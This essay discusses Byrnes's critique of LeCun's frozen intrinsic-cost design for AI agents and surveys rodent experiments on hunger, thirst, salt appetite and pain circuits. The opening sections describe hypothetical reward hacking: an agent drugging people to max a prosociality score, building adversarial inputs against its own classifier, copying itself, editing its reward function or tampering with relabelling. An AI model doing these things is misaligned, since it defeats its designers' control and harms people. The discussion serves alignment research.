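Byrnes guesses that LeCun might build those drives with a Prosociality Score Model, a network trained on human ratings of video and then frozen. The robot first moves about roughly at random while its camera and microphone record. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. The score is a weighted average of the answers, with a negative weight for pain, and a high score means a low intrinsic cost.

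This method can cover anything that human raters can recognise in a recording, including every social drive on LeCun's list. But a scene the engineers didn't want can also score highly. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip until, delirious, they thank it over and over. This scene would score 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain, which adds up to 40 with equal weights. A pleasant afternoon with friends might score 8, 7, 9 and 3, minus 1 for a sore knee, for a total of 26. Byrnes adds that the AI would not necessarily try to create the heroin scene, just as he is not trying to obtain heroin, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

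He then describes two problems of generalisation. The classifier has to score scenes unlike any people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has carried out. He relates the first to outer alignment, by which he means whether the cost function tracks what the designers intended, and the second to inner alignment, by which he means whether the agent's judgement of a plan tracks the cost function.

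The classifier's problem can arise even when every human label is right. Let a robot gather its training data in a visitor centre where a screen shows whoever is smiling at the camera. Write x₁ = 1 if a smiling person is present and x₂ = 1 if a picture of a smiling person is present. In this building the two always occur together, so the data contain only the cases (1, 1), which people label 1, and (0, 0), which they label 0. The classifier's score is

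f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and it fits the labels perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Both | Neither | Person only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The engineers want the top row, but the labels give no reason to prefer it. If training starts from zero weights and follows the slope of the squared error, both weights grow at the same rate and end at 0.5. If the screen is so large and bright that a picture produces x₂ = 2, the error on the smiling cases is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)². The second weight then grows twice as fast, and training ends at (0.2, 0.4). With these weights, a person alone scores 0.2 and a picture alone scores 0.8. Ten screens score 8 if their inputs add up, so putting up a wall of screens earns a far higher score than cheering someone up.

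More recordings from the visitor centre would not change this. One picture without a person, labelled 0, would force w₂ to 0 and w₁ to 1, but somebody has to think of including it. If n features always occur together, the labels give only one equation for n weights, and engineers need n − 1 further cases to separate them, such as photographs, masks, actors and people who smile because they are afraid.

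A commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested relying mainly on self-supervised learning. A network trained on a lot of video would already have useful features, and a modest number of labels could then teach a simple classifier to identify human feelings from them. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would do this anyway, and that the hard problem was a different one. Such a network might well represent a person and a photograph separately, so it would need fewer labels to tell them apart. It would still need some, because self-supervised learning doesn't determine which of the two ought to matter.

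Planning makes these errors worse because it searches for states with unusually low cost. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI finds films of happy people pleasing because they trigger the classifier. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain texture changes raise the score enormously. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Usually an outside attacker constructs them, but here the agent would construct them against a network inside its own cost module. Byrnes allowed that the problem might be less severe if the classifier took latent variables as input instead of video, but saw no reason it would disappear.

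The critic can still make mistakes after the classifier is repaired. If the robot has the ideal weights (1, 0) but has only been in the visitor centre, its records still pair every smile with a picture, and the critic may learn to predict a low cost from pictures. The critic will correct this prediction after the robot has hung up a few posters to no effect. The mistake is harmless with posters, but in *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of his working ideas, Byrnes points out that for some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing the reward function, correction afterwards is too late.

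His clearest example of a critic that departs from the underlying reward is human behavior around addiction. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some go further and take naltrexone for an opioid addiction or disulfiram for alcoholism, which in effect changes their own reward function. Most people would call this wise, but a programmer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would have reason to worry if the agent did the same.

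Engineers could add a penalty for unfamiliar situations to keep the agent where its classifier and critic are reliable. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but thinks the obvious versions would prevent the agent from learning new things or doing research. He also says that if engineers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could check directly what the agent was motivated to do, and the cost function would not have to be perfect.

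### A crude detector that teaches a better one

Infants learn to recognise hands early and without labels, even though hands are small and constantly change shape, which makes them hard for a computer to find. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) presents a model that learns to recognise hands from a stream of unlabelled natural videos. The model starts with a simple built-in detector for "mover events". A Technion talk abstract defines these as events in which a moving region of the image reaches a stationary region and causes it to move or change. A typical case is a hand picking up a cup.

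1. The built-in detector finds a mover event and marks the moving region as a likely hand.
2. A learning system collects many such regions and learns what they look like, and also where they tend to be in relation to the rest of the body.
3. The learned detectors can then find a hand that is not moving anything, including one in a still picture.
4. At the start of each mover event, the model also extracts an image of the person's face, using a face detector that it already has, and learns to associate that image with the direction of the object touched.

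Step 4 works because people tend to look at what they are about to pick up. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the resulting system estimated the gaze direction of people it had not seen before almost as accurately as adults did under similar conditions. The test used 700 images of eight people, with each person left out of the training data in turn, according to Ullman's slides for the research centre CBMM.

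The Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby* reports that the team compared films of hands manipulating objects with films shot as if by a baby watching its own hands, and found that mover events taught the model more effectively than the alternatives. The experiment shows that a very simple cue can be enough to teach a computer about hands and gaze, but not that infants use this cue.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) generalise the idea in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. Learning that only predicts its input may neglect features that matter greatly to the animal but have little effect on the input's overall statistics, such as where somebody is looking. They propose that the genome supplies "bootstrap cost functions", approximate training signals that guide learning towards such features. A face detector might need little more than a rule for detecting two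 dark dots above a line. A genome seems able to specify circuits this simple, since the frog's retina contains one that detects small moving objects such as insects, and a mover detector needs only local calculations of motion.

They raise the objection that a crude innate detector seems unable to train a detector better than itself, and answer that the learned detector can use different evidence. The mover cue works only while a hand is moving something, but a detector trained on appearance also works on a hand at rest. Detectors based on motion, appearance and body position can then help train one another. In the model of Ullman and colleagues, the combination outperformed every cue it started from.

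How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the crude detector makes. Suppose it marks 100 image regions and 80 of them are hands. If the other 20 are unrelated things such as a door, a ball and a curtain, a learner that looks for the shared pattern will find the hands. If all 20 are cats' paws, the learner may acquire a concept that includes both hands and paws. Using several detectors helps only if their mistakes differ. Two detectors that each fire wrongly 10% of the time will both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if both make errors on the same scenes.

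Photographs of smiling people would satisfy almost any visual cue for a smile. The mover cue avoids this problem, because a photograph of a hand never moves a cup. But a detector trained on the appearance of hands would still respond to the photograph, and a film of a hand moving a cup would satisfy even the mover cue. The model of Ullman and colleagues learned entirely from film, so it never had to distinguish filmed hands from real ones.

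A learned concept, such as that of a hand, still has to be connected to a motivation. Byrnes proposes that the brain does this with learned predictors of its innate reactions, which he calls Thought Assessors. As Adam Marblestone describes them in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, each one lies in the learning subsystem, probably in the striatum and related regions. It receives input from many neurons there and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Inputs that help the prediction keep their connections, while the connections of other inputs weaken. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each trained on its own innate signal.

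Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Byrnes thinks that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but no signs of serious trouble. A predictor of that reaction could gradually connect it to more abstract situations with the same mixture of threat and safety, which would explain why adults laugh at jokes or out of nervousness. The genome would then need to specify only the reaction and its physical trigger, because the abstract triggers would be learned.

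A Thought Assessor, like LeCun's critic, learns to predict something innate. The critic's estimate goes to the planner, while a Thought Assessor's prediction also goes back to the steering subsystem, which can then produce a real reward or punishment in response to a thought. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why this matters with the example of an innate detector that can respond to a big spider in view, but not to the belief that one is hiding nearby. If the critic alone generalised from the visible spider to the hidden one, it would soon learn that closing one's eyes makes spiders harmless, since no punishment follows. If the generalisation happens before the reward signal, the belief itself causes the punishment, and the critic keeps treating the hidden spider as bad.

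The predictor would then have to avoid unlearning its response while the spider is out of sight. If its output starts at 1 and each minute of learning with the innate detector inactive moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, the output falls to 0.35 after ten minutes and 0.12 after twenty. Byrnes thinks that a detector of other people underlies compassion, and he suggests that it learns only when innate cues such as a face, a voice or a touch are present. The detector would then still respond to thoughts of absent friends, because their absence would not retrain it.

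Byrnes notes that this account is simplified. If the detector learned only when people were present, it would get only positive examples, and a detector that always fired would fit them perfectly. A working version would need negative examples, or an innate signal that varies in strength while people are present.

Even so, of the proposals that extend the cost to other people, this one handles a changing latent state best. The innate cues depend on the senses, which do not change, and each meeting with a person supplies new labels for the current code. The proposal's weakness is that during a long period without people, the code can drift out of alignment with the frozen detector, just as it can with a frozen cost. The first cry or grimace would restart the learning, but any plans the robot acted on before then would not account for their effects on people.

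To accommodate such a system, LeCun's agent would need an intrinsic cost with its own sensory inputs, and trainable predictors that feed that cost. The drive as a whole would then no longer be immutable, though the innate cues could be.

The biological evidence is suggestive at best. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to the song the bird memorised from its tutor, and these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. This is good evidence that a reward can depend on a learned standard, but not that a Thought Assessor supplies it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate teaching signals. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, describes it as "far from validated in its details".

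### Refitting the cost

Engineers could also accept that the world model's code will change and correct the cost each time it does. They would keep a library of recorded scenes with human labels, run the recordings through the new encoder after every update, and fit the cost again. The rotation example needs only two scenes. After the quarter turn, the trapped hand has the code (0, 1) and should cost 1, while the dripping tap has the code (−1, 0) and should cost 0. For a linear cost IC(s) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, these labels give

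w₂ = 1 and −w₁ = 0

so the new cost reads the second number instead of the first. In general, if the code turns by R, the weights must turn with it, because (Rw)·(Rs) = w·s. With 1,000 numbers in the latent state, 1,000 independent scenes would determine a linear cost exactly, and fewer might do if engineers can rule out most directions in advance.

The library has to contain the original video and sound, because stored codes become useless when the encoder changes. The critic has the same problem, because LeCun's memory stores latent states with their intrinsic costs, and after an encoder update those records would still hold the old codes and costs. The agent would have to re-encode its experiences or discard them.

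Refitting preserves the meaning of the labels, including their mistakes. If every smile in the library comes with a picture, the new cost will confuse smiles with pictures just as the old one did. Refitting also cannot settle distinctions that the raters never had to make. Suppose an early world model represents real and pretended pain in the same way, and a later one separates them. If the library contains no scenes of people pretending, its labels do not determine whether an actor's pretended pain should have a cost, so somebody has to decide.

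This gives up the strict immutability that LeCun wanted, because the cost function changes while the library and the fitting procedure stay fixed. That could be a reasonable trade if the agent cannot influence the library or the procedure. But an agent that could add scenes, choose when to refit or affect the raters could lower its future costs by changing how they are calculated. Innate cues that train a detector carry a milder form of the same risk, since an agent that avoids people in pain also misses the examples that would teach it to recognise pain.

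### Simple to write, hard to get right

LeCun prefers specifying an objective over programming behaviour because it takes less work and requires designers to hard-wire fewer brittle assumptions. Marblestone and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, suggesting that it may be much easier for a genome to specify a cost function from which the solution can be learned than to specify the solution itself.

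A short objective can still be hard to choose. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it learns to win. If a programmer swaps the signs, a change of two characters, it learns to lose with equal skill. The choice of objective matters more as agents get better at learning.

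Earlier research on self-driving cars suggests that experts often design reward functions badly, even for a task far better defined than empathy. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions in papers from leading venues and found near-universal flaws. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes a common reason. The true measure of success is often a reward of 1 for succeeding at the end and 0 otherwise. An agent learns very slowly from this, so experts substitute a function that gives more frequent rewards and adjust it by trial and error. LeCun's engineers could adjust the intrinsic cost the same way before freezing it, but they would be testing it on an agent with less experience and fewer options than the agent would later have.

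In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field of research on this problem. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience linked to AI, where researchers study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from rewards but mostly ignore how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce them. He criticises LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton for proposals he considers cursory and flawed, but credits them with making proposals at all. The biological part of his programme would use wiring maps of the brain and other experiments to find out how human rewards lead to compassion, and the engineering part would look for new kinds of reward function.

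Byrnes is most interested in reward functions that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as on what it visibly does. Such a function might penalise an undetected lie, which a function of outward behaviour alone cannot do. It would also have to find the relevant thought in a learned world model, so it faces the full grounding problem. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes a reward function, which has to be executable code, from a description of the motives one wants an agent to have. He thinks that even mathematical versions of such descriptions usually don't explain how the code would identify a human, or a human's desires, in a network that started out random.

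One commenter there proposed avoiding learned concepts by making agents risk-averse and paying them to cooperate. If an agent values wealth w at u(w) = 1 − e^(−w), a certain payment of 2 is worth 0.86, while a 10% chance of gaining 1,000 by rebelling is worth only 0.1. An account balance has a known location, as a battery reading does, so this is in effect a body-sensor drive with a carefully chosen utility function. It might give an agent a good reason to cooperate if the agent cannot alter the balance, but it would not give the agent a reason to care about anyone's pain.

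The overview of Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series he has revised into 2026, still lists the right code for the reward function as an open problem. In his critique of LeCun's paper, he argues that work on the rest of such an agent should stop until somebody solves this problem. He is hopeful mainly because people are sometimes kind, so some arrangement of innate drives and learning must be able to produce kindness. He admits that this may not carry over to machines, since for all he knows kindness requires a human body and a childhood among other people, at human speed.

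## Circuit experiments on hunger, thirst, salt and pain

Researchers have found many of the neurons behind hunger, thirst, salt appetite and pain, and can switch them on and off in living rodents. These drives have sensors in the body, so researchers can use them to test the simplest proposal, which is that learning attaches a fixed signal to foods, places and other things the genome could not anticipate.

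The experiments share a few methods. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light from an optical fibre to make them fire or stop them firing. Chemogenetics does the same with a drug. To record activity, researchers add a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active neuron. A slower method is to examine the brain afterwards for Fos, a protein that neurons produce soon after being very active.

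### Hunger as a teaching signal

AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells named after a peptide they release, are probably the closest thing in the brain to LeCun's battery gauge. Hormones such as ghrelin activate them when the body is short of energy. Stimulating them makes a full mouse eat voraciously.

Such a signal could teach an animal about food by making food more rewarding, or by being unpleasant in itself, so that the animal learns to like whatever makes it stop. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence for the second. The researchers gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels without calories and stimulated the AgRP neurons while the mice ate one of them. The mice then liked that flavour less than before. In hungry mice, the researchers instead silenced the neurons during one of the flavours, and the mice came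 to prefer it. The more the silencing reduced a mouse's eating in a separate test, the more its preference shifted (a correlation of 0.74 across 29 mice).

The effect did not depend on eating. Hungry mice spent more time in the half of a box where the researchers silenced their AgRP neurons, although the box never contained food. A fall in the neurons' activity seems to make the animal prefer whatever flavour or place it is sensing at the time, though nothing in the neurons specifies either. A drop in the battery cost similarly trains LeCun's critic to predict a lower cost near chargers.

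The signal changed which places and flavors mice preferred, but its effects on learning were limited. Unlike nausea, it produced no aversion to saccharin. Stimulating the neurons while mice were on one side of a box did not reliably make them avoid that side. They learned to avoid it only over several sessions in which crossing between sides switched the stimulation on and off. Betley and colleagues also failed to teach mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to end the artificial hunger.

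They could still use actions they had learned before. In another test, hungry mice pressed a lever for pellets, and the number of presses needed for each pellet kept rising. Eleven mice stayed hungry and pressed at a steady rate for 15 sessions. Eleven others had as much food as they wanted between sessions and pressed only because the researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons. At first they pressed about as much as the hungry mice, but by the last session they pressed little more than they did without stimulation. Eating could not turn off the artificial hunger, so the pellets apparently lost their value as relief. This fits well with the idea that AgRP activity is an unpleasant signal, though the stimulated mice still ate heavily when they didn't have to work for food.

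The same team stimulated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that detects the need for water. Mice drank within minutes and learned to avoid the side of the box where the stimulation occurred. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* argues that this unpleasantness makes an animal drink, which the earlier experiments had not settled.

### Neurons that respond before the first bite

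In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded AgRP neurons in fasted mice and found that the neurons' activity dropped within seconds of a food pellet's arrival in the cage. On average, 96% of the change was complete before the first bite. The researchers had expected activity to fall slowly as food reached the blood, as it should if the neurons only tracked the body's nutrient levels.

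| What the mouse met | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| Fasted, chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Fasted, rubber stopper | +5% |
| Fasted, peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Fasted, peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Fasted, hidden peanut butter it could only smell | −12% after 1 minute, back to baseline within 8 |
| Well fed, chow | −5%, no clear difference from an inedible object |
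| Well fed, peanut butter | −24% after 5 minutes |

When the researchers removed the chow after two minutes, activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons adjust in anticipation of a meal's effect.

Their method measured only the average over many neurons, and they acknowledged that a minority might do the opposite. Betley and colleagues could check this because they imaged individual neurons. When hungry mice ate chow, activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons and rose in one. A wooden block caused only a brief dip that ended soon after the mouse touched it. Calcium imaging measures firing indirectly, but electrical recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* also showed a large drop during feeding.

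Part of the anticipation is certainly learned. At first, a short sound and light did not reduce the neurons' activity. After Betley and colleagues had repeatedly followed this cue with liquid food, the cue alone reduced the activity, and the food added little. An innate part is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues saw the neurons respond the first time mice encountered chocolate, but chocolate may smell enough like familiar foods to trigger a learned response. The response also became faster with experience, and its time constant fell from 40 seconds to 17 by the fourth trial.

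The drop seems to combine a fast response that predicts food with a slower one that depends on the nutrients received. Garfield, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons*, traced an inhibitory input linked to the rapid suppression by food cues. Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of gut-brain communication underlying hunger*, put nutrients directly into the stomach, bypassing sight, smell and taste, and found lasting inhibition proportional to the calories.

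A robot's battery gauge with these properties would jump towards full when the charger came into view and sink again if nobody plugged the robot in. Engineers would call it faulty, but it would let the robot stop searching once it had found the charger, which is roughly the purpose Chen and colleagues propose for the response in mice. The danger is that a picture of a charger would raise the reading too, though in mice the response fades unless food follows.

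LeCun's design has no counterpart to the learned cue that quiets the hunger neurons, but the cue's effect fits Byrnes's account, in which learned predictors called Thought Assessors send feedback to innate circuits. The experiments do not identify a Thought Assessor, and the input that Garfield and colleagues traced is not necessarily one.

The early drop is also a problem for the idea that hunger works only by being unpleasant, because if food silences the neurons before the meal, they can hardly be driving each bite. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers another explanation, based on experiments that stimulated AgRP neurons before food was available and then stopped. Mice came to prefer the flavours and foods that followed the stimulation, and after a single trial they overate a food that had come after it. So the same neurons can make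 a flavour less attractive when they fire during eating and more attractive when they fire beforehand. Betley and colleagues had expected hunger to involve both kinds of signal. A designer who uses a single number that rises with need, as in LeCun's hunger term, leaves out this effect of timing.

### Learning what counts as food

An animal also has to learn which things reduce the need. Taste is an initial guide, since mice like sweetness without training, but a sweetener without calories can taste as sweet as sugar.

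Tan and colleagues (2020) gave mice a 48-hour choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K. According to *Learning of food preferences*, the mice drank similar amounts of both at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. Glucose in the intestine, unlike the sweetener, activated a group of neurons in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a relay in the brainstem. The signal travels there along the vagus nerve, and cutting the nerve in the neck abolished the response. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that silencing either the vagal neurons or their brainstem targets prevented the preference from developing but left the innate attraction to sweetness intact.

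Mice therefore have two fixed signals for sugar. One makes them try sweet things, and the other distinguishes the ones worth drinking again. The second signal doesn't need to carry information about the bottle or flavour, because it arrives from a known place in the gut and learning links it to whatever the animal drank.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, trace the signal to a type of cell in the gut lining. Fat seems to work similarly, since *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that fat infused into the stomach activates the same brainstem region. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine quickly activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

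The gut sensor is more selective than the tongue, but it can also give a false signal. It depends on a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the gut lining, and the vagal neurons respond to other sugars that this protein carries, including one that the body cannot burn. The fixed circuit detects molecules of roughly the right shape, which in a mouse's natural diet nearly always provide energy.

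The role of the vagus nerve is still disputed. In several older studies, animals whose vagal branches had been cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose, so there may be another route to the brain. It is also unclear whether the rodent findings apply to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a 2026 review, cautions that they do not establish how children choose food.

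### How a late alarm finds the right flavour

The problem is harder with poison, because illness may begin long after the meal. By then the animal has stopped tasting the food and has seen, smelled and done many other things. A hardwired illness signal has to change the value of one of these experiences, but nothing innate specifies which one.

In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice grape Kool-Aid. The drink was new to some mice, while others had already drunk it safely on four days. Thirty minutes after the mice drank, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. Two days later, the mice for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

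The alarm comes from neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, that contain a peptide called CGRP. They connect to the central amygdala, among other places. Stimulating them half an hour after the drink could replace the injection altogether. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways in which the flavour and the alarm might meet:

- The neurons that responded to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins.
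- The alarm might switch those same neurons on again.
- The alarm might activate other neurons, which would join the flavour's pattern later.

To decide between them, the researchers followed individual neurons in the central amygdala through drinking, illness and the later test. The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons, and water activated 11%. Almost all of the neurons became less active after the drink, which counts against the first idea. Stimulating the CGRP neurons reactivated the flavour neurons but had little effect on those that had responded to water. The flavour neurons that the CGRP neurons activated most also responded more strongly to the flavour two days later. These results support reactivation over the recruitment of other neurons.

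Turner argued that a genome cannot wire a circuit to a concept whose location depends on learning. In these mice it doesn't have to, because the genome can specify that CGRP neurons connect to the central amygdala, a large enough target for innate wiring, and the recent meal determines which neurons there respond to them. The signal would still reach the neurons that currently encode grape, even if those neurons differed in another mouse or had been different in the same mouse a month earlier.

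Researchers are still studying how the flavour neurons stay ready for half an hour. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint, *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, that parabrachial neurons release acetylcholine in the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later falls ill. Acetylcholine makes the amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help link the flavour to the later illness, and reducing its release in genetically altered mice weakened this learning.

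The learning also stabilised the amygdala's pattern for the flavour, which held steady from day to day after the illness, whereas patterns for flavours without unexpected consequences degraded. A designer could copy this by penalising drift only in the parts of the latent state that have preceded a large intrinsic cost. The rest of the model could still learn, but the protection would begin only after something bad had happened.

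The method relies on timing and novelty, so it can link illness to the wrong cause. This happened in every mouse that learned the aversion, because the injection caused the illness and the Kool-Aid was harmless. Only the mice's prior knowledge that the familiar flavour was safe kept them from linking it to the illness. Blocking the connection from the CGRP neurons to the amygdala weakened the learning but did not abolish it, so other pathways also contribute.

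*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that these alarm neurons can affect learning without affecting behaviour at the time. They also fire during normal eating. Silencing them while mice licked liquid food did not change how much the mice ate or how they spaced their meals, but it impaired what the mice learned about the taste.

### The salt experiment

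In all of these cases, an animal could learn a thing's value from what followed it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) set up a case in which past experience was misleading. They used 12 rats, each with a thin tube leading into its mouth.

1. In training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater then ran into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing.
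2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.
3. One night the researchers injected two drugs that create a need for sodium, a state these laboratory rats had never been in.
4. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. At its very first appearance the rats went to the salt lever, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.
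5. Only then did they taste the salt again. They now licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar, about 40 times as often as before.
6. After several days with free access to salt, the rats had normal sodium levels again, and the lever lost most of its attraction.

A critic that stores past costs would get step 4 wrong. Suppose the strong salt solution has an intrinsic cost of 1. Every record in the critic's memory then has the salt lever followed by a cost of 1, so the critic predicts 1. The drugs don't alter those records. If salt now has a cost of −2 and each new taste moves the prediction a tenth of the way to −2, the prediction becomes negative only after four tastes, whereas the rats needed no new tastes.

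It would not be enough to tell the critic about the body's sodium. Let L = 1 when the salt lever is present and D = 1 when the body is depleted, and let the critic predict

TC = w₁L + w₂D + w₃LD

D was 0 in every training record, so the data fix w₁ at 1 and leave the other two weights undetermined. Changing w₂ would affect the critic's predictions for all three levers, but the rats did not change their behaviour towards all three. Only a large negative w₃ would reproduce the rats' behaviour, and they could not have learned it from their experience.

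The result makes sense if the rats had learned what the lever predicts as well as how unpleasant it was. Let T = 1 for a strong salt taste and 0 otherwise, and let an innate function score the taste according to the body's state:

IC = T(1 − 3D)

The expected taste has a cost of 1 when sodium is normal and −2 when the rat is depleted. For the lever that predicts nothing, T is 0 and the cost stays at 0. Learning links the lever to the taste, and the fixed function gives that taste a new cost when the body's sodium level changes. Robinson and Berridge give much the same explanation, that the rats used a sensory memory of saltiness rather than a memory of its value.

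This is good evidence that an innate function can score predicted states, as LeCun's intrinsic cost does. His planner would approach the lever if its world model predicted the taste and its intrinsic cost received the sodium level. The outdated critic could still keep the agent away if the innate score were milder. In this example, the critic would add 1 to the innate score of −2, and the agent would still approach because the total would be −1. With an innate score of −0.5, the total would be 0.5 and the agent would stay away.

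Rats do not always plan this consistently, however. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats in need of salt often failed to perform an action that had once earned it until they had tasted salt while salt-depleted. A distinct cue seems to matter. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* recounts that salt-depleted rats have also drunk bitter or sour liquids that had once accompanied salt, even when the liquids contained no salt and the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state. Training on the sugar lever may also have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive.

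The 2009 model describes the change with a factor κ for the body's state. Leaving out later rewards, the cue's pull is r + log κ, where r is its learned value. In the training state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If r is −1 and κ rises to 20, the pull becomes about −1 + 3 = 2. The formula matches the reversal, but if κ applied to every cue, it would also make the blank lever attractive. The cue's specific link with saltiness must therefore explain why the cue becomes attractive and the blank lever does not.

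It is less clear where the brain makes the calculation. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the sodium need together sharply raised Fos levels in several reward regions, most of all in the nucleus accumbens, but this is only a correlation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) later found that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the body's sodium balance. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce salt appetite in that study.

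The innate function is useful for the grounding problem because it needs only two inputs, the taste of salt and the level of sodium, and the body measures both. The lever can be anything the animal can learn about.

### Drives that turn each other down

The parabrachial nucleus also relays pain signals. Phua, Tan and colleagues distinguished two of its pathways in mice (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, 2021). One leads to the central amygdala and carries danger signals. The other leads to the lateral hypothalamus, and stimulating it made mice eat less often and work less hard for food. Pain can thus reduce eating through a pathway separate from the one that carries danger signals.

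Hunger also weakens inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows tissue damage, according to work by Alhadeff and colleagues (2018) cited in *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*. The effect involves neuropeptide Y, one of the substances AgRP neurons release, and manipulating it in the parabrachial nucleus can mimic hunger's effect. This is useful because a starving animal with a sore paw still has to look for food.

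In LeCun's agent, the configurator would handle such conflicts by lowering the weight on pain, with no minimum to stop it. The circuits in mice suggest an alternative in which the adjustment is part of the fixed function. Let h be hunger and p be lasting pain, both between 0 and 1:

IC = h + (1 − 0.5h)p

A well-fed animal with p = 0.6 has a pain cost of 0.6. At h = 0.8, the weight on pain falls to 0.6, which reduces the cost to 0.36. The weight cannot fall below 0.5, however intelligent the rest of the agent becomes. This minimum is useful because a body without pain is in danger, as the injuries of people born without it show.

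The salt experiment shows why simple weights are not enough. If strong salt has a positive cost, no positive weight can make that cost negative. The fixed function has to combine the taste with the sodium level before it produces a score.

The brain probably has something like a configurator too. People are worse at noticing a painful stimulus while a demanding task occupies their working memory, and that kind of control depends on much more than the body's needs. The animal studies suggest that several important adjustments have dedicated wiring, so a learned controller need not manage all of them. There is less evidence on how those adjustments combine when hunger, thirst and pain are all strong together, since most experiments vary only one or two.

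### How fixed are the circuits?

No brain circuit is strictly immutable in LeCun's sense. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats only salt water to drink for 24 hours, which changed their later preference for salt. Neither dehydration alone nor salty food had this effect. A preference test cannot easily show whether the drive itself changed or the rats learned something about salty drinks.

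According to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, briefly stimulating AgRP hunger neurons also produces lasting changes at their connections with several groups of target neurons. This might help an animal remember where it found food. Because the changes are downstream of the hunger signal, the signal could stay the same while its influence grew. LeCun's rule would not cover such changes, because it protects the cost function but not the parts of the agent that respond to the cost.

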